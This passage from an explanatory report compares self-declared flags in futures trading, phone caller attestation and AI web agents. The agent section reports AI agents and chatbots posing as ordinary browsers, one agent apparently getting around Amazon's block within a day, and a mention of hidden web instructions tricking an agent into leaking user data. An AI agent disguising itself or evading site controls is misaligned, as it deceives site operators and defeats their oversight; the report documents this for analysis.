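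The clearing member, the firm that guarantees a trader's access to the exchange, is responsible for the tag. Its position resembles that of an acquirer in card payments. CME Group expects the clearing member to tell customers about the tag and to verify with them that they fill it in correctly. The member must also act if it knows, or should know, that a customer's tags are wrong.

### Algorithm numbers in Germany and the EU

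A German law on high-frequency trading took effect in May 2013, and its requirement to flag algorithmic orders followed in April 2014 (FIA, 2014). *Algo Flagging* (2014), a guide from the German derivatives exchange Eurex, explains why flags were required. When a person placed each order, investigators knew whom to ask about it. With automated trading, knowledge about an order was spread across a firm's staff, firms were reluctant to explain their strategies, and it was hard to prove that anyone had intended to break the rules.

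The German rule therefore requires a number for each algorithm as well as a flag. The rule covers any algorithm that automatically decides at least one of the following: the instrument, whether to buy or sell, the size, the order type, the price limit, the trading venue, or when to send the order. The number must identify the whole chain of automatic decisions behind the order. If a program has five blocks of instructions and an order passes through blocks 5, 3, 4 and 1, the firm could label that path 5341. An order that took a different path would need a different number.

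The number identifying the algorithm that created an order can be lost before the order reaches the exchange, even when everyone follows the rule. Suppose firm B's algorithm, numbered 123, sends an order through firm A. If A only forwards the order, it must pass on B's number. If A's own algorithm changes the price, A must send that algorithm's number, say 456, and may leave out B's. If it does, the exchange knows which algorithm last changed the order but not which one created it.

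MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, extended algorithm identification across the EU in January 2018. Eurex's *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements* describes separate fields for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that decided how to execute it. If a fund manager chose to buy a share and left the timing to a program, the firm would enter the manager in the first field and the program in the second. CME's single digit cannot record this division. The investment field applies only when the firm trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money, according to the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*.

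### Two borderline orders

Suppose a program proposes buying 50 oil contracts at $70.10, and a trader clicks to accept. CME's definitions support tagging the order as either automated or manual, because a computer generated it but a person intervened with a mouse and sent it whole. CME's advisory does not address this case, so two honest firms could tag the same order differently.

The German guidelines cover algorithm-generated orders that enter the exchange "without human interference". Under that wording, an order that a person must click to submit seems to need no flag.

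MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading refers to "limited or no human intervention", and ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, expects some firms to argue that a trader's approval takes them outside it. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) rejects this argument because the algorithm has still determined the price or quantity. But if the program only points out that oil looks cheap and the trader sets every detail of the order, the trading is not algorithmic.

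In the second case, a trader decides to buy 10,000 contracts and starts a program that buys them in small lots over the afternoon. All three sets of rules treat the orders as automated, even though a person started the program. CME's reason is that the program, not the trader, generates the orders that reach the exchange.

ESMA's definition makes it harder for a firm to avoid the rules with a token human click, but it also covers far more trading. ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as an exception now. A yes-or-no flag under that definition would therefore have the same value on most orders, so the number identifying the algorithm is more useful than the flag.

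### The automated share of futures trading

In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, Haynes and Roberts (2019) used CME transaction data to measure how much trading was automated. Both were economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator. They compared two periods of two years, each starting in November, and separated automated from manual trades by characteristics recorded with each trade, presumably including the tag.

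| Product group | Automated share of volume, 2014–16 | Automated share of volume, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Equities | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |

The split also showed where people still traded by hand. In futures on the S&P 500 share index, automated systems accounted for 77% of the volume in single contracts but only 32% in spreads, which combine several contracts in one trade. Futures on the Nasdaq 100 were the one major product in which the automated share fell, although their total volume rose from 134 million to 176 million contracts.

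The accuracy of these figures depends on the accuracy of the labels. If 5% of automated metals volume was labelled manual and no manual volume was labelled automated, the true automated share for 2016–18 would be about 71% instead of 67.6%. If firms became more careful about labelling, the data could also show a rise in automation that had not happened.

The labels were probably right in most cases, because orders labelled automated behaved differently from those labelled manual. They were executed faster in every product Haynes and Roberts examined. Traders labelled automated often closed a position within a minute of opening it, while those labelled manual held theirs much longer in most products. Random labels would not produce such differences, but a few firms could have mislabelled all their orders without changing this pattern.

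### Fines for wrong tags

Published penalties for a wrong tag appear to be rare. CME Group fined the broker Interactive Brokers $10,000 for submitting inaccurate values in the manual indicator and for several other failures (*Notice of Summary Action*, 2023). The broker had used operator IDs, which should identify whoever entered an order, for more than one person. It had also failed to show that it could monitor an automated system at all times. CME did not state how many tags were wrong, whether they marked automated orders as manual or the reverse, or why the errors occurred.

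The table lists this case with five other fines for wrong order data under Rule 536.B, from CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2021) to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2024).

| Firm | Period of the violation | What was wrong | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DV Trading | July–September 2020 | Operator ID on manual messages | $2,000 |
| Futures International | April–June 2022 | Account numbers, use of holding accounts | $1,000 |
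| Interactive Brokers | January–March 2023 | Manual indicator, operator IDs, monitoring | $10,000 |
| Archr | April–June 2023 | Account numbers | $2,000 |
| BGC Financial | October–December 2023 | Account numbers and types | $5,000 |
| TP ICAP | January–March 2024 | Account numbers, use of holding accounts | $3,000 |

Six cases are a small sample. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices* counted 846 notices between 2018 and 2024, which may include other fines for wrong tags.

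CME doesn't explain in any of the six notices how it found the problem, but every violation period is exactly one calendar quarter, which suggests a routine data review rather than a tip-off. CME treated all six cases as reporting infractions and did not find that any of the firms meant to deceive. Interactive Brokers' mix of faults looks more like badly configured systems than a plan to pass off machines as people, though the notice doesn't rule out intent.

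Two cases about operator IDs come closer to deliberate conduct. In CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2017), a panel found that Xiaofen Li had used one ID both for an automated system trading silver and for manual orders on the opposite side of the market, although CME requires separate IDs for these. Li, who neither admitted nor denied the findings, was fined $15,000 and suspended for five business days.

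The other case concerns Wing Fung Futures, whose automated system traded against clients who regularly lost money. Its employees also entered orders under clients' IDs. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2024), the firm agreed to pay $100,000 and give up $4,011 in profits, also without admitting or denying anything. The panel found that the firm's leaders did not know or understand the rules. Most of the misconduct did not involve the IDs, so the fine is a poor guide to the penalty for a false tag alone.

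### What an exchange can check

An exchange can check the tag against the operator ID. At CME, a team that runs an automated system may share one ID, but only for automated orders. If an order has a team ID and a manual tag, one of them must be wrong, and a computer can check every order for this mismatch. The check can't detect a firm that puts a trader's personal ID and the manual tag on a machine's orders, because those two fields are consistent with each other.

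CME can also demand a firm's own records. Clearing members must ensure that a complete log of messages is kept for at least five years, with timestamps that are accurate to the millisecond or better and that the person entering the order cannot alter. CME Group's *Order Modification* specifies that the log must include the manual indicator, so an auditor can find a tag that changed between the firm and the exchange. A tag that was false from the start would match in both records, and the auditor would have to examine the trading software or question the staff.

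An auditor can check the tags against order timing, which the firm does not declare itself. If one operator ID sends 40 separate orders in a second, all marked manual, the tags are almost certainly false. The time an order takes to execute is less informative, because, as Haynes and Roberts point out, a manual order can execute within milliseconds if a fast machine trades against it. The time between a price change and the firm's response is a better measure, since a person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react. But this test would miss a program that waits a few seconds before each order, and it gives little help in detecting a person's order marked as automated.

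Eurex checks algorithm numbers against a register and sends an error report to any firm that uses an unregistered number, but a firm could still attach a valid number to the wrong algorithm. Eurex's *MiFID II/MiFIR order flagging requirements* (2026) announced that the error reports would include the exact time from 9 November. From the same date, a firm registering a new or substantially changed algorithm also has to enter the code TC to certify that it has tested the algorithm. That code is also self-declared, although Eurex plans to request documents about testing methods each year, starting in early 2027.

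### Why there are so few cases

One explanation is that firms gain little from a false tag. CME's advisory attaches no fee, delay or refusal to either value, whereas a casino that used its true merchant code could lose many of its payments. With so little to gain (Becker's g is close to zero), even a small chance of a $1,000 fine could be enough to keep most firms honest. But if automation makes intent harder to prove, as Eurex suggested, a manipulator might want to mark manual orders as automated.

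The other explanation is that the exchanges find few of the false tags that exist. More than three years after the tag became compulsory, the CFTC (2014) reviewed CME and the Chicago Board of Trade, which belongs to the same group, and found that their programmes were generally in compliance but had several deficiencies. It told the exchanges to make their reviews of firms' order records effective and timely, to check at least once a year how firms assigned IDs to automated systems, and to set a minimum fine that was "meaningful" and "sufficient to deter recidivist behavior".

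The later fines show that CME now reviews order data, but not that it reviews every field equally well. Four of the six cases involved account numbers. A wrong account number is comparatively easy to find, because the trade must end up in somebody's account and the records will then disagree. No such mismatch follows from a wrong manual tag. Reviews could therefore produce many account-number cases and few tag cases even if both errors were equally common.

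The penalties would also do little to deter a firm with a real motive to mislabel its orders. CME Group can summarily fine firms $1,000 to $10,000 per offence for inaccurate data, and its audits of trade records allow for some honest error. According to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2023), Citigroup was in violation because its data-entry errors exceeded a 10% threshold. That audit came under a different part of Rule 536, but a similar allowance for the tag would let a firm mislabel thousands of orders.

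CME has few cases of deliberate mislabeling, probably mainly because traders gain little from it, while weak checks may hide many accidental cases. Random audits with a published error rate would show how common the mistakes are. Until then, the record gives little reason to expect senders to be honest when a flag costs them money, as an AI-agent flag could if shops refused agents' orders.

European firms have more to gain from avoiding the algorithmic label. Those that trade algorithmically must test their programs after each material change, show that their systems can handle twice their recent volume, and assess their own compliance every year. A firm avoids these requirements if it persuades its regulator that its traders make the decisions. ESMA warns that firms may under-report their algorithmic systems without a common understanding of what counts as an algorithm. A firm can do this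 without falsifying individual orders by adopting a narrow definition and applying it consistently.

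## Signed caller-ID statements that were false

A caller can easily fake the number that appears on the other person's phone (spoofing). To make this harder, the United States has required phone companies since June 2021 to sign a statement about each caller's right to use the number shown. In January 2024, a phone company put genuine signatures on thousands of false statements, for calls that imitated President Biden's voice.

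### Levels A, B and C

The signing system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, describes it in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The originating provider, the company that puts a call onto the network, creates a short record with the caller's number and a letter from A to C, signs it, and sends it with the call. The recipient's provider then checks the signature.

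| Level | Does the signer know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | An office calls from a number the signer gave it |
| B | Yes | No | The office uses a number from another phone company |
| C | No | No | A call arrives from abroad |

The provider that originates a call chooses its attestation letter. Under the technical standard, each provider decides what counts as a customer's legitimate right to a number. The standard's only warning is that a provider's reputation may depend on how strict the provider is.

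The receiving company can verify who signed the record and that the number and letter did not change in transit, but it cannot see the contract or identity checks behind the letter. Many companies use the letter in software that blocks calls or labels them as spam, so a false A can help an unwanted call get through.

Callers therefore have a reason to want an A, and the originating provider has a reason to give them one, because it earns money from their calls. The telecoms company ZipDX told the FCC that some providers may also choose too low a level so that their calls attract less scrutiny.

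### The calls that imitated President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, voters received 9,581 calls in which an AI-generated imitation of Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign for Biden and had nothing to do with the calls.

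Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of these calls onto the network and signed them all at level A, according to the FCC's notice of a proposed fine, *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024). In July 2021 its customer, Life Corporation, had ticked a box on a one-page form written by Lingo to certify that it would identify its own customers and had a verified association with the numbers they used. Lingo's policy was to accept such a certificate as grounds for level A, even for numbers that came from other phone companies.

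Lingo also relied on its earlier research into Life and on 16 years of Life's calling patterns. It did not check whether Life's customer had the right to use this number. A long and apparently satisfactory relationship is some evidence that a customer is honest, but Life was passing on calls for others, about whom Lingo knew much less.

Lingo gave the FCC two explanations. In February it blamed a switch that had "inadvertently signed" the calls at level A, and in March it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The FCC did not establish which was correct. It faulted Lingo for failing to check the number but did not allege that Lingo knew the number was fake.

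The Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, identified Lingo within ten days of the calls. Lingo named Life, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership. Voice Broadcasting's client was the political consultant Steve Kramer, who admitted responsibility. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told other phone companies that they could block all of Lingo's calls if it did not act within 48 hours.

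In May the FCC proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified. The parties settled in August for $1 million, payable in four instalments over a year. In the settlement, also titled *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo admitted the facts about its signing practices and accepted a 36-month compliance plan. The plan requires Lingo to collect records that confirm the identity of certain business customers and to report regularly to the FCC.

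The most useful term now lets Lingo sign a call at level A only if Lingo itself provided the number. Lingo can check this against its own records instead of relying on a customer's promise. The rule disadvantages honest customers who bring a number from another phone company, since Lingo can no longer give their calls an A even if they prove the number is theirs.

### A genuine signature on a false statement

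A valid signature on a call, like any digital signature, shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement's truth has to be checked separately. In the New Hampshire case, a receiving company could confirm that Lingo had vouched for the displayed number. But the number was already false when Lingo signed the record, so checking for later changes could not reveal the error.

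The company that assigned the number is much better placed to know whose it is. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that an originating provider could give an A if it had assigned the number itself, or if a customer that is also a phone company presented a "delegate certificate". In this digital document, the company that assigned the number confirms who may use it. A general promise like Life's would no longer be enough. The FCC also asked whether other businesses should be able to use these certificates.

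A call can be fraudulent even when its A attestation is true. A fraudster who openly rents a number has the right to use it, and the originating provider can truthfully say so. The FCC acknowledged in October 2025 that authentication often does not tell people who is calling. Access to numbers therefore matters too, and on 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from obtaining American numbers directly (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

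### How many robocalls carry an A

The most recent figures come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls, so it gains if phone companies worry about both. Its data cover calls that hundreds of its customers received from other phone companies. In August 2026, 54.8% of these calls arrived signed, up from 38.0% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

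The last column below is an estimate that combines the two columns before it.

| Level | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls at this level | Estimated share of signed robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 39% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 16% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 45% |

The estimate is rough because the shares for the three levels add up to only 47.5%, less than the total for signed calls. In its August figures, TransNexus also doesn't explain how its software recognises a robocall or say what share of all robocalls arrive signed.

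A call signed C was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one signed A, so the letter carries some information. But A is so common that it appears on a large share of signed robocalls. An A is even more common among the worst sources. The ten providers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed in August 2026, compared with 89.4% in September 2025. The ten may not be the same companies in both months, so the drop does not show that any of them became more careful.

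Many of those A's may also be true, because a robocaller can have a right to its number. Calls from spoofed or invalid numbers are a better test. The FCC quotes three relevant figures, all from organisations with an interest in the rules:

- The American Bankers Association, whose members want to stop criminals from impersonating them, analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half arrived signed at level A or B. Every A on these calls was wrong, but a B could be correct, since it does not vouch for the number.
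- Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, put the share of illegal calls signed at level A at 48%. Illegal calls are not always spoofed, so this is not a rate of false statements.
- Transaction Network Services, which sells call analysis to phone companies, looked at calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Certain large carriers had signed about 8% of theirs at level A, and smaller carriers 57%.

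The last figure is the clearest evidence of false statements, because nobody has the right to use an invalid number. A phone company could also catch invalid numbers automatically before signing. The gap between large and small carriers suggests that many smaller ones do not run even this check, although the data come from one company's systems.

### Traceback and third-party signing

Investigators traditionally trace a suspicious call by asking each phone company where it got the call, working back to the source. A signature can shorten this search by identifying the originating provider at once. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, the industry body that sets the rules for signing certificates, says in its annual report that signatures make tracing faster, but gives no times (STI-GA (2026)).

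For several years the signature could name the wrong company, because a provider could have its calls signed with a contractor's certificate. Since 18 September 2025, an FCC (2025) rule has required each provider to choose the attestation level itself and sign with its own certificate, though a contractor may still do the technical work. More than 550 companies joined the signing system in 2025, most of them between June and September, bringing the total to over 1,900.

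A signature may still not identify the caller, because a provider that sells service through a chain of resellers may know only the first one. Signatures can also be lost, since older parts of the phone network cannot carry them, and the FCC is concerned that some companies deliberately send calls through those parts. Nearly half of calls arrive unsigned, so a missing signature is weak grounds for blocking a call.

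### The register of phone companies

Phone companies must also register in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where they certify that they have introduced STIR/SHAKEN and explain how they prevent illegal calls. Other companies may accept calls only from providers in the database, so removal cuts a company off from American networks. The database listed 10,872 providers in April 2026. The FCC removed 14 providers on 2 September (Sandberg, 2026, *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers*).

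A company can be removed for lying about something other than its calls. In March the FCC removed the provider Belthrough, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). Belthrough had certified under penalty of perjury that it would help with investigations, then failed to cooperate. That failure was much easier to prove than thousands of false A's would have been, because the FCC knew whether Belthrough had answered it.

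But removal from the register is not always permanent. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 entries that broke its rules. The STI-GA found only 52 possible matches among the companies allowed to sign calls, and by the end of 2025 seven had lost their signing rights after removal. Some companies had another valid entry, perhaps under an affiliate's name, and others quickly filed a new one that met the rules. When the FCC (2026) proposed stricter entry requirements in July, it acknowledged that its rules had to keep ahead of bad actors' ability to enter and stay in the register.

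### Does traceability keep signers honest?

Supporters of STIR/SHAKEN can reply that a signature is useful even on a false statement, because it helps investigators find whoever made the statement. When the FCC announced the Lingo case, it called the system a "digital identifier" that helps with tracebacks.

The Lingo case partly supports this. The FCC does not say whether the signature led investigators to Lingo, and they might have found the company without it. But the signature gave the FCC a specific false statement to punish. The FCC fined Lingo for its A-level attestations, which the company could hardly deny having made.

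The settlement came to about $251 for each of the 3,978 calls. By Becker's reasoning, if a false A earns a phone company one cent, a penalty of that size is enough to deter it as long as at least one false A in about 25,000 leads to a penalty. That rate should be achievable against a company like Lingo, which has assets and a business to protect.

The record is much weaker after investigators identify a company. ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, so finding the main sources does not seem to be the hardest part. Phone companies were earning money from calls sent by a provider called SK Teleco. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, said they kept accepting its scam calls even though repeated tracebacks had shown them where the calls came from.

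The STI-GA can revoke a company's right to sign calls, but it has mostly used this power to enforce payment and reporting requirements. In 2025 it revoked the rights of 99 companies for not paying fees and another 99 for not supplying revenue data, and later reinstated 60 of them. It told the FCC that it had never permanently revoked a company's rights on its own initiative for any other reason. It had acted after FCC enforcement, and had contacted some companies about improper attestation levels, but said these companies had corrected the problem.

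A false A-level attestation is harder to prove than an unpaid fee because it takes evidence about a particular customer and number. Even so, the FCC thinks the STI-GA may be too forgiving and relies too heavily on formal complaints. Its May proposal would require the STI-GA to seek information from the traceback group and from companies that analyse calls. It would also require checks on a company's owners and business before the company could sign calls. At present an applicant needs a revenue form on file, an industry code and a place in the register, none of which shows that it is a genuine business. Investigators who trace a signature may therefore reach a shell company whose owners are ready to abandon its name.

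## How AI agents identify themselves on websites and in code

Browsers and AI agents identify themselves to websites with a User-Agent string, which their developers can word freely. American phone companies must sign a statement about each caller's right to a number, but no such rule covers visits to websites. Some agents declare themselves in the string, while others send the same one as an ordinary browser. Amazon has been suing the maker of one of these undeclared agents since November 2025.

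### The User-Agent string

A well-behaved bot puts its own name in the user-agent string. OpenAI, for example, has published the names ChatGPT-User, OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot for its bots. A site owner can list such names in a public file, robots.txt, to ask those bots to stay away, but a bot that ignores the request can still load the pages.

Browsers sent misleading user-agent strings long before AI agents existed. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* quotes the string from a recent version of Google Chrome, which contains the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit, Chrome and Safari. Many sites search the string for a familiar name and switch off features if they don't find one, so the makers of new browsers copy the strings of established ones. A misleading string is therefore weak evidence that anyone meant to deceive.

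Websites can restrict AI bots that identify themselves or charge their operators, which gives operators another reason to disguise their bots. In August 2025, Amazon changed its robots.txt file to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land. A month earlier, Cloudflare had begun testing a service that lets sites charge AI crawlers for each page. If a site charges one cent a page, an operator whose bots load a million pages would owe $10,000, which it could avoid by making the bots look like people using Chrome.

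### What developers say about their agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. For 21 of the agents, they found no documented practice of identifying the agent as AI to users or third parties by default. Seven developers published stable User-Agent strings and the network addresses their agents use, so a site can check one against the other. Six agents used User-Agent strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, as a person's browser would. Only one agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

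The AI Agent Index drew on documents, websites and demos and did not test what the agents send, according to its *Further Details*. Some of the 21 may therefore disclose more than their documents show. Thirteen of the 30 are products that businesses use to build their own agents, and the developers of these products generally leave disclosure to those businesses. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of them sent substantive comments.

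The six agents with Chrome-like strings are more direct evidence, though some may not be hiding on purpose. An agent built into a browser on someone's laptop will connect from a home IP address whatever its developer intends. By contrast, the company behind the agent Browser Use openly advertises that the agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

### Tracing what chatbots read

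Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, tested behaviour directly, although they studied chatbots that look things up rather than agents that buy things. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site had ten details, such as a home town or a favourite food, that changed from visitor to visitor, so one visitor might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. The server counted visitors as different if they had different User-Agent strings or came from different networks.

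After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered that Alice came from Los Angeles, its information had probably come from the visitor that was given that version. The researchers counted only matches on at least two details. Each detail had at least 1,000 possible values, so two would match by coincidence only about once in a million times.

Researchers could trace the sources used by 18 chatbots. Six of these (ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar) repeated details that the sites had given only to visitors with ordinary browser strings. Kimi's answers drew on visits under eight browser and app names, and the researchers suspect that it rotates them to avoid detection. However, a chatbot company may buy web content from a supplier, so these results don't prove that the company itself chose the misleading string.

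Seiden and colleagues also found ten chatbots that repeated details given to the crawlers of the search engines Google, Bing and Brave. The visits labelled Googlebot came from Google's own network, so the label was true, but the site could not tell from it that Qwen, a chatbot from the Chinese company Alibaba, would use the text. A site that wants to keep its text out of these chatbots might have to leave Google's search results as well. A German trading firm's report can be similarly true but incomplete if it names the last algorithm that changed an order but not the one that created it.

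The study covered only 20 sites, and the researchers sent all their questions from one American university, so chatbots may use other strings elsewhere.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its bots. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it benefits from publicity about evasive ones, but it described an experiment to support the accusation. It registered new web addresses that no search engine listed and used robots.txt to ask all bots to stay away. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received details of what was on them.

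According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived with a user-agent string for Chrome on a Mac, from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. Cloudflare estimated 3 to 6 million such requests a day, in addition to 20 to 25 million declared ones. In the same test, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it requests from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers for many customers. It said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because undeclared requests don't reliably identify their sender. But Perplexity's objection is about the number of disguised requests and doesn't explain how Perplexity could describe Cloudflare's test sites.

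Perplexity also argues that loading a page because a user asked about it isn't crawling, since AI assistants "work just like a human assistant", so robots.txt should not apply. This could justify loading the page, but it is a weaker defence of sending a Chrome user-agent string. As Staufer and colleagues note, Perplexity publishes a separate name, Perplexity-User. The company uses it for visits made at a user's request, so it evidently accepts that such visits can carry a label.

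In the spring of 2026, Seiden and colleagues traced Perplexity's answers only to its declared bot and to Googlebot. Perplexity may have changed its practice since Cloudflare's test, or it may have had no reason to hide, because the sites had been open to all bots for two months.

### Amazon's complaint about the Comet browser

Amazon's lawsuit concerns Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in AI agent called the Assistant. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), when a user asks the Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The requests to Amazon come from the user's own computer, and the user is logged in as usual.

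*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, gives Amazon's account of a dispute over Perplexity's Comet browser. Perplexity had agreed in late 2024 to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent using the store while identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block.

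Kaba argued that Amazon must be able to recognise agents so it can monitor them and restrict those that harm its customers. For example, Comet didn't offer shoppers the option to add a product to a delivery already on its way. The letter also cited reports that criminals could hide instructions in web pages to trick Comet into handing over a user's data.

Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to take away its customers' choice. It said Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", including an assistant who acts for you (Customer Experience Dive). It also argued that companies shouldn't be able to push users towards particular technology to sell more advertising (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

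Both companies have money at stake. Amazon charges sellers to place their products high on the page, and an agent can skip those products. Educated Guesswork, whose author used to work at Mozilla and believes that browsers should serve their users first, makes this point against Amazon. But shoppers can't easily tell whether Comet's choices serve them any better.

The blog also defends the Chrome string on the grounds that Comet is built on the same open-source code as Chrome and needs sites to treat it the same way. That is a good reason to include Chrome's name, but Comet could still add its own, as Microsoft Edge, which uses the same code, does at the end of its string. But the privacy-focused browser Brave also sends a string like Chrome's, and nobody mistakes its users for robots.

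Amazon wanted a string that shows when the user has activated the agent, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026). Comet's name alone would not show this, because a person may browse in Comet for ten minutes and then ask the Assistant to finish the order, and the name would be the same throughout. Amazon also said it would use the string to block the Assistant, so Perplexity would have lost access to the store by flagging its agent honestly.

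### Where the case stands

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's Assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts. The order never took effect because the courts put it on hold during the appeal, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain.

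On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The federal anti-hacking law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that the Assistant is a tool and that the person using it is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions, which by themselves do not count as entering Amazon's servers. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

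The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. They considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak, and thought shoppers would blame the Assistant for a poor experience because they had chosen to use it.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. It said its ruling covers only "access" under the anti-hacking law, on the facts before it (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims, claims based on other kinds of harm, and cases about more autonomous agents remain open, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). An agent that visits Amazon from its developer's own servers might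 also be treated differently, because the user's computer would not be making the requests.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

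The dispute then returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon relies on contract law in the complaint and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. For agent flags, the main question is now whether Amazon can enforce the rule in its Conditions of Use that agents must identify themselves.

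That rule may bind the wrong party, because shoppers agree to Amazon's conditions when they open an account, but the developer writes the User-Agent string. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what legal risk Perplexity's users would face if Perplexity isn't liable. Amazon could presumably close a shopper's account, but that would punish someone who may never have heard of the string.

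Amazon has also used its conditions against Meta. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's shopping agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

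### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a scheme for signing an agent's visits so that a site doesn't have to rely on the User-Agent string. Visa's protocol for shopping agents builds on it.

1. The agent's operator publishes its public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software adds a line with the address of the operator's website, so that the recipient knows where to find the public key.
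3. The software signs chosen parts of the request, along with an expiry time and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
4. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the site decides whether to admit the agent, block it or charge it.

A scraper can copy ChatGPT Agent's User-Agent string in seconds, but it can't produce OpenAI's signature without the secret key. Signing therefore works well against impersonation of a particular company's agent. It does much less to expose agents that pose as people, because they can leave the signature out.

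Anyone can register a web address for a few dollars and publish a key there. The site an agent visits still has to decide whether to trust the agent's operator, and a new address with no history gives it very little basis for that decision.

Signing is easier for some agents than for others. ChatGPT Agent runs in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so the secret key can stay with OpenAI. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on users' machines, and if every copy contained the same secret key, somebody would soon extract it and use it elsewhere. Perplexity's servers could sign each request instead, but the browser would then have to contact them before loading a page.

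The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024 as RFC 9421. In 2025 it set up a working group to build a standard for bots and agents on that method, starting from existing drafts. Cloudflare was already checking these signatures. In October 2025 Amazon's cloud business announced that agents using its hosted browser could sign their requests this way, while Amazon's shopping business was demanding that Comet identify itself. Adoption was still low at the end of 2025, with only one of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index signing its requests.

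### What an unsigned visit tells a site

Suppose agents make 500 of a site's 10,000 visits and sign 100 of those 500. The other 9,900 visits are unsigned, and 400 of them come from agents. A missing signature therefore lowers the chance that a visitor is an agent only from 5% to about 4%.

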